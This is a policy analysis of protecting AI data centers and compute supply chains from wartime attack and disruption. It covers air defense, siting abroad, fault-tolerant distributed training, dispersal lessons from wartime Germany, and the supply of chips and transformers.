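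Russia has made operators responsible for protecting their facilities. A decree from late August 2026 lets the government temporarily take over critical facilities whose operators fail to protect them, including from drones, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. The Yandex strikes began about six weeks later, which left little time to build defenses.

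### Military air defense

Air defense is the only measure here that can stop a missile before it arrives. Soliman describes two ways to organize it. A government can place defenses around particular data centers, or it can rely on the national system that also protects cities and military bases. National coverage may be more expensive, because defending a whole country is harder than defending a few points. It may also be riskier for the data centers, because the same defenses have to protect everything else.

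According to figures that Soliman cites, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones during the war by May 6, and 150 of the missiles and 253 of the drones hit something. About 95% of the drones hit nothing, and Soliman concludes that defending data centers is "eminently feasible". That seems too optimistic. Some of the drones may have crashed or missed on their own, and even if defenders do stop 95% of drones, how well that protects one site depends on how many the attacker sends.

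The table assumes that each drone has the same chance of getting through, independently of the others. In the last column, a second layer of defense around the site stops 95% of the drones that pass the first.

| Drones sent at one site | Chance that at least one gets through, one layer | Chance with two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 12% |

Two layers make a large difference, which is a reason to put dedicated defenses around the few most important sites. Real results would probably be worse than those in the table, because a large attack can overwhelm both layers at once or exhaust their ammunition. According to RUSI, one of Iran's wider aims is to use up the Gulf's air defense stocks. But if a site has no single point of failure, it can keep running after one drone gets through.

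Governments can't defend every data center this way, so they have to set priorities. Soliman compares a 50-megawatt site with a 5-gigawatt one and says that the protection each deserves depends on its function as well as its size. To reduce exposure, a government should protect sites that train frontier models ahead of equally large sites that serve customers.

Legal status can help determine which sites are protected first. In Ukraine, designating cloud systems as critical infrastructure would give them priority for air defense and guaranteed power, according to the Atlantic Council (2026). But designation doesn't add interceptors, so protecting these systems leaves less protection for some other site.

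### Building at home or abroad

The security of a site also depends on which country it is in. Brookings, an American research institute, compares building data centers in the United States with building them abroad. In some parts of the United States, a new data center waits years for a grid connection, and some counties have halted construction. Other governments offer abundant energy, quick permits and subsidies, and Gulf state funds also provide capital. But building abroad may save less time than it seems, because the United States still gets power to new sites faster than most countries do.

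Building abroad also brings risks. Foreign spies and insiders may find it easier to steal from a site or sabotage it. The host country's laws may allow its government to demand data or interfere with operations. The host also gains leverage over the United States, because moving a data center elsewhere is expensive. No agreement with the host can guarantee that a third country won't attack.

An example with invented numbers shows how to weigh speed against physical risk. Suppose a site abroad could run for all of the next five years, while one at home would start a year later and run for four. If there is a 5% chance at the start of each year that an attack destroys the foreign site for good, it provides about 4.3 years of computing on average, slightly more than the home site's four. At 10%, it provides only about 3.7 years. The two sites provide the same amount at about 7%.

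A government should accept less risk than this calculation implies. An attack on the site is most likely during a war or crisis, when losing its computing power would hurt most, and the calculation leaves out theft, foreign law and dependence on the host.

Brookings suggests deciding separately where to do each kind of work. There is a good case for serving customers from abroad. By Soliman's figures, data takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to users in South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the eastern United States. This shorter delay matters little for a training run that lasts weeks. Training and research should therefore stay at home, or with a close ally outside the range of likely attackers, unless power at home is so scarce that the alternative is not to build at all.

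The planned 5-gigawatt UAE campus would put a very large amount of computing within reach of Iranian drones. Its capacity would equal about a third of all the capacity that Epoch AI now tracks, though that share will be smaller by the time the campus is finished.

A foreign company's data center may add less to the host country's own AI development capacity than its size suggests. The UAE's two main AI computing companies can buy advanced American chips without a license only until April 6, 2027, unless they become US companies or Washington decides otherwise, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Much of the software is also American. A government in this position should count only the computing it could keep using if relations worsened.

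A country under attack may be safer building its data centers abroad. Ukraine moved much of its government computing out of reach of Russian missiles in 2022, but the Atlantic Council points out that it then depended on network links that Russia could attack. An Oracle executive told The National that customers in the Gulf now ask about "digital embassies", which would let them move a system to another country while keeping it under their own country's law. Banks and other regulated customers would need their regulators' approval, so a country that may want this option should arrange it before a war.

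### Signs that protection is misdirected

A site can be no safer than the least protected thing it needs to run. Suppose a data center has one hall and one substation, and each independently has a 20% chance of being knocked out during a war. The chance that the site stops is 36%. If the owner makes the hall invulnerable, the chance is still 20%, because the substation is still exposed. If the owner instead halves the risk to the hall and adds a second, independent substation with the same 20% risk, the chance falls to about 14%.

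Fortifying the data hall still has some value because it protects the chips. If an attack destroys the substation but not the chips, the site can restart once it has power again, without having to buy new chips. But a government that pays for thick walls to keep training going should also check what else training depends on, such as the substation.

Several other signs suggest that money is going to the wrong place:

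| Sign | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| The backup site is within range of the same attack | One campaign can disable both, as in Bahrain |
| The only copies of important data are on the site | The data may be lost for good even if the building is repaired |
| The site can detect drones, but nobody there may stop them | The equipment gives warning but little protection |
| The chips are underground and the cooling equipment is exposed | An attacker can stop the site without reaching the chips |
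| Air defenses cover a customer-service site but not the main training site | The government is protecting services, not development |
| Security rules delay every new site by years | The country loses more computing to the rules than it would to a likely attack |

An inspector can check most of these in a few days with the site's plans and a list of everything that enters it, including electricity, water, fuel and data. For each item, the inspector should ask how long training could continue without it and how long a replacement would take. If training could continue for only a few minutes and a replacement would take a year, the next protection money should go to protecting that item.

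## Spreading training across distant sites and what it costs

An attacker may destroy a data center however well the developer guards it. Spreading a training run over several sites limits the loss only if the remaining sites can continue without the destroyed one, and many ways of splitting a run don't allow that.

### Why training usually happens in one place

In the standard method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of a batch of data, and calculates how each weight should change. The groups then combine their changes, update all the copies identically and start the next batch, so one slow or failed machine can hold up the rest.

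Distance makes the exchange harder. Suppose two sites share the training of a model with one trillion weights, store each proposed change in two bytes, and finish a step every 20 seconds. After each step, each site has to send the other 2 trillion bytes, or 16 trillion bits:

$$\frac{10^{12} \times 2 \times 8}{20} = 8 \times 10^{11} \text{ bits per second}$$

With 20-second training steps, the sites would need to exchange an average of 0.8 terabits per second in each direction, about 80 times what a fast business internet connection carries (10 gigabits per second). This assumes that the chips keep working while the data travels. If they have to wait, a link of that speed adds 20 seconds to every step and halves the speed of training. To keep the wait down to one second, the sites would need 16 terabits per second.

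If the sites exchange updates only every 100 steps, they have 2,000 seconds to send the same amount of data. The average rate falls to 8 gigabits per second, which would fit on the business connection.

Traffic within each site is much heavier than traffic between sites. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips holding its parts have to exchange results many times in a single training step. Developers normally keep that exchange within one site and split only the data between sites.

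### Exchanging updates less often

Sites that train alone for 100 steps drift apart, because each learns from different data. DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), a method developed at Google DeepMind, brings them back together. All $M$ sites start from the same weights, $\theta_{\text{old}}$. Each trains alone for a while, and site $m$ ends up with the weights $\theta_m$. The method then averages how far the sites have moved:

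$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m\right)$$

DiLoCo treats $\Delta$, the average change in the sites' weights, as the direction for one large training step and adds momentum from earlier steps. This method produces much better models than averaging the weights alone. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, cuts the model into pieces and sends them at different times while training continues, so the network doesn't have to carry the whole model at once. But the sites still have to keep pace with one another, and losing one can halt the rest.

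The newest version removes that requirement. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) describe a central program, the synchronizer, that merges updates from whichever groups of chips report in time, even if only one does. It counts updates more heavily from groups that have processed more data. A group that drops out can rejoin later by copying the current model weights from another group.

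The synchronizer also waits briefly for late groups when it has time to spare. In a test that mixed faster and slower chips, the average score on image tasks was 37.6 when every group waited for all the others, 25.7 when the synchronizer didn't wait at all, and 37.0 with the brief wait.

Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the method, compares it with conventional training:

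| Measure | Conventional training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Network speed needed across eight data centers (simulated) | 198 gigabits per second | 0.84 gigabits per second |
| Share of time spent on useful training with frequent failures (simulated) | 27% | 88% |
| Average test score (real training) | 64.4% | 64.1% |

The failure simulation assumed 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, so a chip failed roughly every 26 seconds. The 27% figure is for a system that stops whenever a chip fails. According to Douillard and colleagues, a system that can drop the failed chips and regroup reached 58%, which is a fairer comparison.

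Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than training with conventional synchronization.

The loss of quality is close to zero in these tests, but the models were small. The trillion-parameter model in the example above is more than 80 times as large as the biggest one tested. The method did keep up with conventional training as the team went from 2 billion to 9 billion parameters, which gives some reason for optimism about larger models. The failures tested were also mostly temporary, whereas an attack might permanently remove an eighth of the chips and leave the rest to finish the run.

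The synchronizer is a new weak point. It runs on ordinary processors and needs far less equipment than training, so a second one at another site would be cheap. A developer that keeps only one, in the same building as a training cluster, could lose both in one strike. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper by other researchers, describes a method that lets machines agree approximately instead of exactly, so that delays and lost connections do less harm. Its tests used models of up to about a billion parameters.

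### What a network of distant sites would cost

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, published in October 2025, works out the cost for a much larger system. The study concerns finding enough electricity rather than surviving an attack. In its scenario, 10 gigawatts of data centers sit beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800-kilometer fiber-optic ring connects the data centers, which together train a 72-trillion-parameter model in about 100 days.

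Each training step takes about five seconds, and the sites exchange updates after every step. To finish each exchange in a quarter of a second, neighboring sites need a connection of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Distance adds little delay, because light travels 4,800 kilometers of fiber in 24 milliseconds.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
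| Laying the fiber | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Building the data centers | $90 billion |
| Servers | $150 billion |
| Extra training time | At most 5 days in 100 |

The network adds less than 1% to the cost of construction. A second ring along a different route would bring the total for both to about $820 million, still under 1%, and the sites would no longer depend on a single set of cables. The price of fiber is therefore no reason for a company that can afford 10 gigawatts to keep training in one place. Methods like DiLoCo are more valuable for connecting sites that nobody planned to use together, as a developer might have to do after an attack.

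The larger drawbacks are harder to put in dollars. Epoch AI mentions permits in many jurisdictions, finding skilled workers at each site, more complicated software and more connections that can fail. A single campus is also more flexible, because it can run any training method that works across distant sites and might be the only place to run a future method that needs constant communication.

Small sites, however, can be quicker to power. Requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the American grid were taking over 55 months, and utilities are wary of building for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. Spreading out could shorten construction but slow training slightly.

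### What large developers do in 2026

The biggest developers already train models in more than one building. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros reported in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024) that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were carrying out plans to train large models across several campuses. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) classifies OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as trained at many sites and xAI's Grok 3 as trained at one. Google trained its first Gemini model in more than one data center, but Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that nobody outside the company knows how many there were or how far apart they were. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four buildings close together, which would do little to protect a run from an attack on the area.

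Equipment for training across longer distances is becoming available. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft intends to link campuses such as Fairwater in Wisconsin for training across regions. It finished the first data center at Fairwater in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). An analyst quoted by Transformer says Microsoft has signed fiber deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. That is far more than Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of a whole training network, though the fiber presumably carries other traffic too.

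Google's most failure-tolerant method still seems to be at the research stage. In July 2026, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) reported that Google was exploring it as a way to use idle chips around its network.

Meanwhile, single sites keep growing, as Epoch AI predicted in its 2025 study. Epoch expected companies to secure the largest sites they could and to spread a training run only when one site couldn't get enough power. If companies do this, the sites will be as few and as large as the grid allows, and a government shouldn't expect commercial multi-site training to provide much protection by accident.

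### Three designs and what happens when a site is lost

A developer with several sites can spread one training run over all of them, do a separate run at each, or train at a main site and keep spare capacity elsewhere. A run spread over several sites works very differently depending on whether it needs all of them.

Suppose a developer has 300,000 chips, enough to train a certain model in 90 days. Each site has a 10% chance of being destroyed during the run, independently of the others. The table's last column shows what happens if the developer loses a site when a third of the work is done. In the last row, the lost site is the main one.

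| Design | Normal length of run | Chance that all training halts | Delay after losing a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, no spare | 90 days | 10% | 1 to 2 years, to build a new site |
| One run that needs all three sites | 90 days | 27% | 37 days if the developer can regroup in a week; otherwise 1 to 2 years |
| One run that tolerates losing sites | 90 days | 0.1% | 30 days |
| Three separate runs | 90 days, but each model gets a third of the compute | 0.1% | None for two of the runs; the third ends |
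| Main site with 200,000 chips, spare site with 100,000 | 135 days | 10%, until the spare takes over | 104 days, including two weeks to restart |

A training run that needs all three of its sites is nearly three times as likely to stop as a run at one site. With 23 sites, as in Epoch AI's network, even a 1% risk at each gives a 21% chance of losing at least one. The fiber between sites adds to the risk, since nobody can guard thousands of kilometers of cable. Three sites can still be better than one, because losing one leaves two-thirds of the chips, but only if the developer has saved copies of the run in the right places and has software that can continue it on the remaining sites.

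The tolerant run does best in the table. If a cable breaks, each site can keep training alone for a while and merge its work later. The run can also add chips partway through. In experiments by Douillard and colleagues, a run that began with four groups of chips and at times expanded to 16 finished in 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for the conventional method. After an attack, a developer could add rented chips in the same way. But nobody has publicly shown that this design works for a frontier model.

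Separate runs suit a country with several developers better than they suit one developer that wants the largest possible model. They also confine corrupted training to one site, whereas it can spread to all the others when sites merge their weights.

Training at one main site and keeping a spare requires no scientific advances. The spare site's chips can run experiments or serve customers until the developer needs them. The drawbacks are that training is slower in normal times and that losing the main site causes a long delay if the spare is small. If the developer split its chips equally between the two sites, the run would normally take 180 days, and losing the main site would delay it by only the two weeks needed to restart.

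For most developers today, it is probably sensible to have a main site and a large second site that is in regular use and can take over, while using less important models to test training methods that can withstand the loss of a site. When a company says it trains across several sites, a government should ask what would happen to the training run if one of them were lost.

### The price of dispersal in wartime Germany

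Germany had to disperse its aircraft industry while Allied bombers were attacking it. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) estimated the lost production from German records and interviews with the people in charge. Germany built 53,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, and bombing prevented an estimated 18,000 more. The survey attributes about half of this loss to destroyed factories and half to dispersal and the resulting inefficiency. Dispersal therefore reduced output by around 9,000 aircraft, or 13% of a possible 71,000. The survey also concludes that the total loss would probably have been as large or larger without dispersal.

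The industry split 27 main plants into about 300 small ones. A senior German official estimated that this required 20% more workers, for jobs such as transport, inspection and tracking down missing parts. Managers and toolmakers were already scarce, and every small plant needed some. When the Junkers company moved engine production into tunnels, it lost three months of output.

Dispersal made the factories hard to find. The Allies estimated German production for 1944 at 22,440 aircraft, when the real figure was 39,807, and they never located the small wooden factories that Messerschmitt hid in forests. But parts had to travel between plants sometimes hundreds of miles apart. Once bombing wrecked the railways, intact factories could no longer deliver finished aircraft.

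The estimate of 18,000 depends on what Germany would have built otherwise. The survey mostly compared output with official plans, and if those plans were unrealistic, the true loss was smaller. The economist who directed the survey's work on overall effects later called the attacks on aircraft plants "sadly useless" in Outlook India's *Corporate Power*, noting that fighter production rose in early 1944 after major raids. But according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's aircraft report, the industry had ordered the materials for that increase months before, and output would have risen further without the bombing. The 13% is best read as a rough guide to the loss.

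The German aircraft industry's experience can't serve as a forecast for data centers. German plants made different parts of the same aircraft, while each site in a shared training run can do the whole job on its own portion of the data. Data is also easier to move than fuselages. Data centers need few workers, and the German industry relied heavily on forced labor, which distorts any comparison of costs.

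Other differences make AI more vulnerable. Before the bombing, most German factories worked a single shift, so they had at least twice the capacity they needed. When bombs destroyed one plant, another could add a night shift, but AI chips already run day and night. Heavy machine tools often survived under the rubble of a bombed factory, but fire ruined electrical equipment, and nearly everything of value in a data center is electrical. A large data center is also much harder to hide than a shed in a forest.

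The danger of a shared dependency does carry over. The German dispersal failed because it depended on railways, and a dozen scattered data centers could fail in the same way if the grid is overloaded or replacement chips run short.

A country can avoid most of the expense of relocation by spreading out the data centers it hasn't built yet. The German Air Ministry finished a dispersal plan in 1942 but didn't order general dispersal until February 1944, partly because industrialists objected to the cost, as American firms would in the 1950s. By then the factories had to move their machinery during a bombing campaign.

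## Reducing dependence on a few suppliers of chips and power equipment

Even a country that spreads its data centers widely may buy nearly all their chips from factories in Taiwan. By the estimates given earlier, losing those factories would delay AI development more than losing the data centers. The electrical equipment for new data centers also comes from a few manufacturers, and buyers already wait years for it.

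### From chip design to finished server

Engineers design an AI chip with specialized software. A factory, or "fab", prints the design onto silicon wafers using lithography machines. A packaging plant then joins the processors to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. Other factories build the finished packages into servers.

| Step | Who can do it at the end of 2026 | Taiwan's part |
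|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and others, mostly American | Small |
| Design software | Three main firms, mostly in the United States | None |
| The most advanced lithography machines | One firm, ASML in the Netherlands | None |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC and, on a smaller scale, Samsung and Intel | Most of it |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Small |
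| Advanced packaging | TSMC and a few others | Most of it |
| Server management chips | ASPEED, with 70% of the market | ASPEED is Taiwanese |
| Server assembly | Perhaps a dozen large contractors | Many are Taiwanese firms with factories in several countries |

The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimate that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors in 2022. Its share of AI chips is probably higher, because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on Taiwan's TSMC.

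Memory production is concentrated in South Korea. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) estimates that two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 85% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the American firm Micron has the rest. Even if every processor factory in Taiwan moved to Arizona, AI chips would still depend on South Korean companies.

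A server's management chip is cheap and easy to overlook, but it has privileged access to the rest of the machine. It monitors the server's temperature and power, even when the server is off. Harris and Harris recommend that the US government promise to buy an American alternative to ASPEED's management chips, so that companies have a reason to make one.

China's strength is in raw materials. It is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, according to Goujon and colleagues, and it controls about 79% of germanium production. Germanium is used in the fiber-optic cables that connect AI chips. Opening a rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years, so a country can build its own chip factories and still depend on China for some of their materials.

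### Power and cooling equipment

| Equipment | Who makes it | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | A few dozen firms, including Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and HD Hyundai Electric | 128 weeks on average in mid-2025; over three years for some orders in late 2026 |
| Transformers that connect power plants to the grid | Largely the same firms | 144 weeks on average in mid-2025 |
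| Large gas turbines | Mainly GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Over five years |
| Smaller gas turbines | More firms | 18 to 36 months |
| Cooling equipment | Many firms, some of them Chinese | Usually months |

National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* reports the transformer averages from a Wood Mackenzie survey. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the United States would have about 30% fewer power transformers than it needed in 2025, and that prices had risen 77% since 2019. The wait of more than three years comes from Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026). Building more transformer factories in the United States would only partly help, because just one US company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the special steel for transformer cores.

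South Korea's HD Hyundai Electric has more than three years of orders to fill and is discussing deliveries as late as 2030, according to Cyprus Mail's *Not just Nvidia* (2026). Jinpan, a Chinese transformer maker, more than quadrupled its new data center orders in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier. Buyers who can't wait for other suppliers may be turning to Chinese ones.

Gas turbine orders rose 72% in 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. The article also reports that Wood Mackenzie expects delivery times to start falling by 2027 as new factories open, but that a developer ordering a large turbine today may still not get it until the early 2030s.

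RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* finds that developers can't solve the shortage by generating their own power, as some hope to, because power plants beside data centers need many of the same parts as the grid. The researchers listed 220 types of equipment and scored the most critical ones on measures such as how few suppliers they have and how unstable imports are. Turbines and other generating equipment were generally more vulnerable than transmission equipment. In their scenarios, disruptions to key generating equipment would leave the United States with 7% to 31% less available capacity by 2030 than it would otherwise have, depending on which parts run short and for how long.

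### Cut-offs and tampering need different remedies

A supplier can stop delivering, or it can deliver something that a hostile state has altered. The buyer knows immediately when deliveries stop, but may not notice an altered part for years, until the attacker makes it fail.

Reducing the risk of tampering can increase the risk of a shortage, and vice versa. Banning a suspect supplier removes a possible source of tampering but creates a shortage. Adding a second supplier makes a country less exposed to a cut-off but gives attackers another factory to target. Stockpiled spare parts don't help if they all came from the factory that the attacker corrupted.

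In August 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14421, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026). It cites hidden remote access and interruptions to trade as reasons for action. It bans new purchases of foreign grid equipment from suppliers linked to certain countries, but only where the Energy Secretary finds an undue risk. The Secretary can approve safe vendors in advance, and must consider whether secure replacements are available before ordering anyone to remove equipment already in use. The detailed rules are due by December 24.

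According to *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (Martin, 2026), Trump's order on foreign power equipment covers suppliers with ties to 24 countries, but China is the only one of them that sells the United States a wide range of this equipment. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that industry representatives support the order's aim but object to restricting equipment by geography instead of by what it can do.

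A foreign government might tamper remotely with a network-connected controller, but it can't do that to a steel tower, wherever the tower was made. Country of origin does matter for supply cut-offs, because a government can stop exports of steel as easily as exports of electronics. A sensible rule would therefore restrict connected equipment according to who could control it, and limit the share of any essential item that comes from one rival country.

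### How strong is the evidence about Chinese parts?

There is good evidence that American data centers depend on Chinese parts. The American Security Project names four Chinese suppliers of circuit boards, optical transceivers and liquid cooling: Victory Giant, Innolight, Lingyi iTech and Feilong. It bases this on a single Reuters story about Google's talks to buy cooling systems from Chinese firms, but other reporting supports the same conclusion. The Daily Beast's *Musk's AI Fortress Hides a Secret That Trump Will Hate* reports that xAI bought 2,000 tons of Chinese-made transformers for its Colossus data center.

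The evidence of tampering is much weaker, and the American Security Project documents no case of it. Harris and Harris state that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed in Chinese-made transformers", apparently based on one CBN News story. Such claims seem to go back to a single 250-ton transformer that the Chinese company JSHP shipped to Houston in August 2019. According to Vice's *The Mysterious Case of the Missing 250 Ton Chinese Power Transformer*, the federal utility that bought it for a Colorado substation sent it to Sandia National Laboratories instead.

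Control Global's *DNI identifies Chinese transformers as cyber vulnerable risks*, a blog post, treats a hidden device in this transformer as established and discusses what that means for some 300 other large Chinese transformers in the US grid. The blogger had written that tests at the utility's site found the device. But Alrich (2020) points out that the transformer went straight from the port to Sandia and never reached the site. The government hasn't published what Sandia found. The government may have had good reasons for taking the transformer, but the public record doesn't show that anyone had altered it.

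A later Reuters story, quoted in Schneier's *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, provides somewhat stronger evidence. Two unnamed people told Reuters that US experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese solar inverters and batteries. Reuters couldn't determine how many units the experts had examined. An undocumented radio is a serious security problem, but a manufacturer might have added it for maintenance or used a standard board that included one.

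Harris and Harris also interviewed a former intelligence official who said the only guaranteed defense is to control the whole supply chain, from mining to installation. No country could do this soon, given China's position in minerals. They add that inspection can't reliably catch an attacker who controls much of the supply chain. They redacted the details, so outsiders can't judge how often inspection would fail.

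Even so, a government can take cheap precautions without proof of past tampering. It can examine a random sample of units in a laboratory, remove remote connections that the operator doesn't need, and require suppliers to disclose every device in their equipment that can communicate. But replacing all Chinese equipment could delay more AI development than the sabotage it is meant to prevent, because the wait for transformers is two to three years.

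### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Mainly protects against | Cost | Delay | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second suppliers | Cut-offs | Higher prices and more testing | Months for simple parts, years for chips | Good for chip design, poor for fabrication |
| Domestic factories | Both | $22.6 billion for one chip factory planned in Texas | About four years for the first Arizona fab | One of ten planned Arizona fabs in production |
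| Allied factories | Cut-offs by a rival | Often less than building at home | Years, if existing factories are full | Strong in memory, lithography and transformers |
| Stored chips | Short cut-offs | About $30 billion per gigawatt | About half a year | Chinese firms hold limited stocks of foreign memory |
| Stored transformers | Cut-offs and damage | About $5 million each | Over two years at present | RAND recommends considering a reserve |
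| Standard designs | Cut-offs and damage | Mostly engineering work | Years, since they suit new equipment best | RAND recommends them |
| Inspection | Tampering | Low for each part | Weeks to months | New US rules due in December |

Allied factories are often the most practical choice for equipment that a country doesn't yet make. Goujon and colleagues point out that American strength in AI chips depends on single suppliers in Asia and Europe, so full independence is unrealistic even for the United States. They recommend that allies pool their demand, because no single Western market is large enough to support new producers that can compete with China's. A war that closed Taiwan's factories might also endanger South Korea's, so a country gains more from allies in different regions.

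### Advanced chips from Arizona

TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 as a $12 billion investment. The plan has since grown to $265 billion and now includes ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research center, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. The first fab began volume production in late 2024. TSMC plans to start production at the second in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). The third is due to receive its machines in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and to reach volume production by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on the fifth phase on December 4, 2026.

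TSMC's existing Arizona fab already produces chips in large volumes. AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there, and Apple expects it to produce over 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona*. But the fab uses a 4-nanometer process, while TSMC and Samsung are shifting most of their capacity to 2 nanometers (smaller numbers mean newer generations). Arizona won't make 3-nanometer chips until 2027, so if Taiwan's factories stopped now, the United States would have a domestic source of good AI processors but not the best ones.

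The United States also lacks enough advanced packaging capacity. Until TSMC or another company adds it, many AI processors made in Arizona will have to go to Asia for packaging before anyone can use them. A government should therefore count only the chips that can go through every production step outside Taiwan, because counting wafers would overstate how many chips it could get without Taiwan.

### What China's effort shows about self-sufficiency

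China is the best test of how fast a country can replace foreign chips, because US export controls have already cut off much of its supply. It is spending close to $100 billion through a state chip fund, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025). Even so, Goujon and colleagues estimate that TSMC's capacity for chips more advanced than 7 nanometers is over 11 times the 7-nanometer capacity of SMIC and Huawei, China's leading producers.

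Those researchers expect China to be able to make processors for at least 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2027. If half the processors work and half the available factory capacity goes to them, the number could exceed 6 million. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its more powerful Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Huawei's leading system needs 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computing power, though China has electricity to spare.

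Memory may hold China back more than processors do. The United States has banned sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, and Chinese firms' stocks will eventually run out. ChangXin, the leading Chinese maker of conventional memory, aimed to mass-produce a version of HBM in 2026 but hasn't yet proved that it can. Its conventional memory, however, is only two or three years behind the best, after the company started from almost nothing a decade ago.

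China also has to replace the foreign machines in its chip factories. Foreign companies have about three-quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools, but sales by the top five Chinese toolmakers have been growing 36% a year, while those of the top five foreign ones have shrunk by 3%. If sales by all Chinese and foreign toolmakers changed at those rates, Chinese firms would overtake foreign ones in a little over three years, though lithography would probably take longer.

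The US Congress is considering a bill that would press Dutch and Japanese firms to stop servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China, and without service the tools would gradually fail. Any country that builds its own fabs has the same weakness, including the United States, whose Arizona fabs need parts and engineers from ASML. A domestic fab is a secure source of chips only if it has a stock of spare parts and trained repair staff.

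### What to store

Stockpiling chips works poorly because a country's total compute grows so fast. At the growth rate in the earlier illustration, a reserve that starts at 10% of the total falls to 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. The country also loses the computing that the stored chips could have done. It makes more sense to use every chip and plan how to pool them in an emergency. Storage space is better used for spare parts that keep existing chips running, such as power supplies and network equipment.

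A transformer bought today will be almost as useful in ten years. Many in the US grid have outlasted their intended lifespans. The transformer that went to Sandia cost nearly $3 million, so a similar one would cost about $5 million after the price rises since 2019. A hundred of them would cost roughly $530 million, a little over 1% of the price of a one-gigawatt data center.

Large transformers are often built to order, so a spare may not fit. Suppose that 20 sites each have one critical transformer with a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If every design is different, the sites need 20 spares to cover any failure. If they share one design, three spares are enough to cover every failure in about 98% of years. An attack could destroy more than three at once, so a government should base the size of the reserve on the attack it fears. It would still need far fewer than 20. A shared design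 could also have a flaw that affects all the transformers, which is a reason to standardize voltages and dimensions but let several companies make them.

Buying a hundred transformers now would leave fewer for new projects, which already face a shortage. A government could instead place orders for delivery over several years and repair old units in the meantime. The US Department of Energy is offering $50 million for refurbishing equipment and $187 million for domestic materials and parts, according to Legal 500's *DOE Opens $237 Million Funding Opportunity For Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026). The department expects to make the awards in September 2027, and the materials projects could run until 2031.

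Officials can start with public import data when deciding which other equipment to store. Arciniegas Rueda, Patel and Andujar Lugo, in *Response to Request for Information on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System*, found that one supplier provided over 95% of US imports of hydraulic turbines in 2025. Such data cost almost nothing to use and help officials identify which equipment to investigate, though they can't prove that a shortage is coming.

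### When subsidies help and when they make things worse

Firms that depend on one supplier already have reasons to find another, so a government needs to know when those reasons are too weak. *Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) studies this using a model in which each firm needs a critical input and can pay for a backup supplier in case the first one fails.

When a firm with a backup keeps selling during a disruption, its customers gain more than they pay. The firm doesn't receive that extra benefit, so it may buy less protection than is best for society. But it may also buy too much, because some of its sales would otherwise have gone to rivals, and those sales are a gain for the firm but not for society. Which effect is larger depends on demand, including how easily customers can replace one product with another.

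Two cases with invented numbers show both possibilities. In each, a disruption has a 10% chance of happening in a given year, and a backup supplier costs $80 million a year.

| | Product with no good substitute | Product with close substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's gain from a backup during a disruption | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Effect on others | Customers gain $500 million | Rivals lose $700 million |
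| Firm's average gain per year | $50 million | $100 million |
| Society's average gain per year | $100 million | $30 million |
| What the firm does | Goes without a backup | Pays for one |
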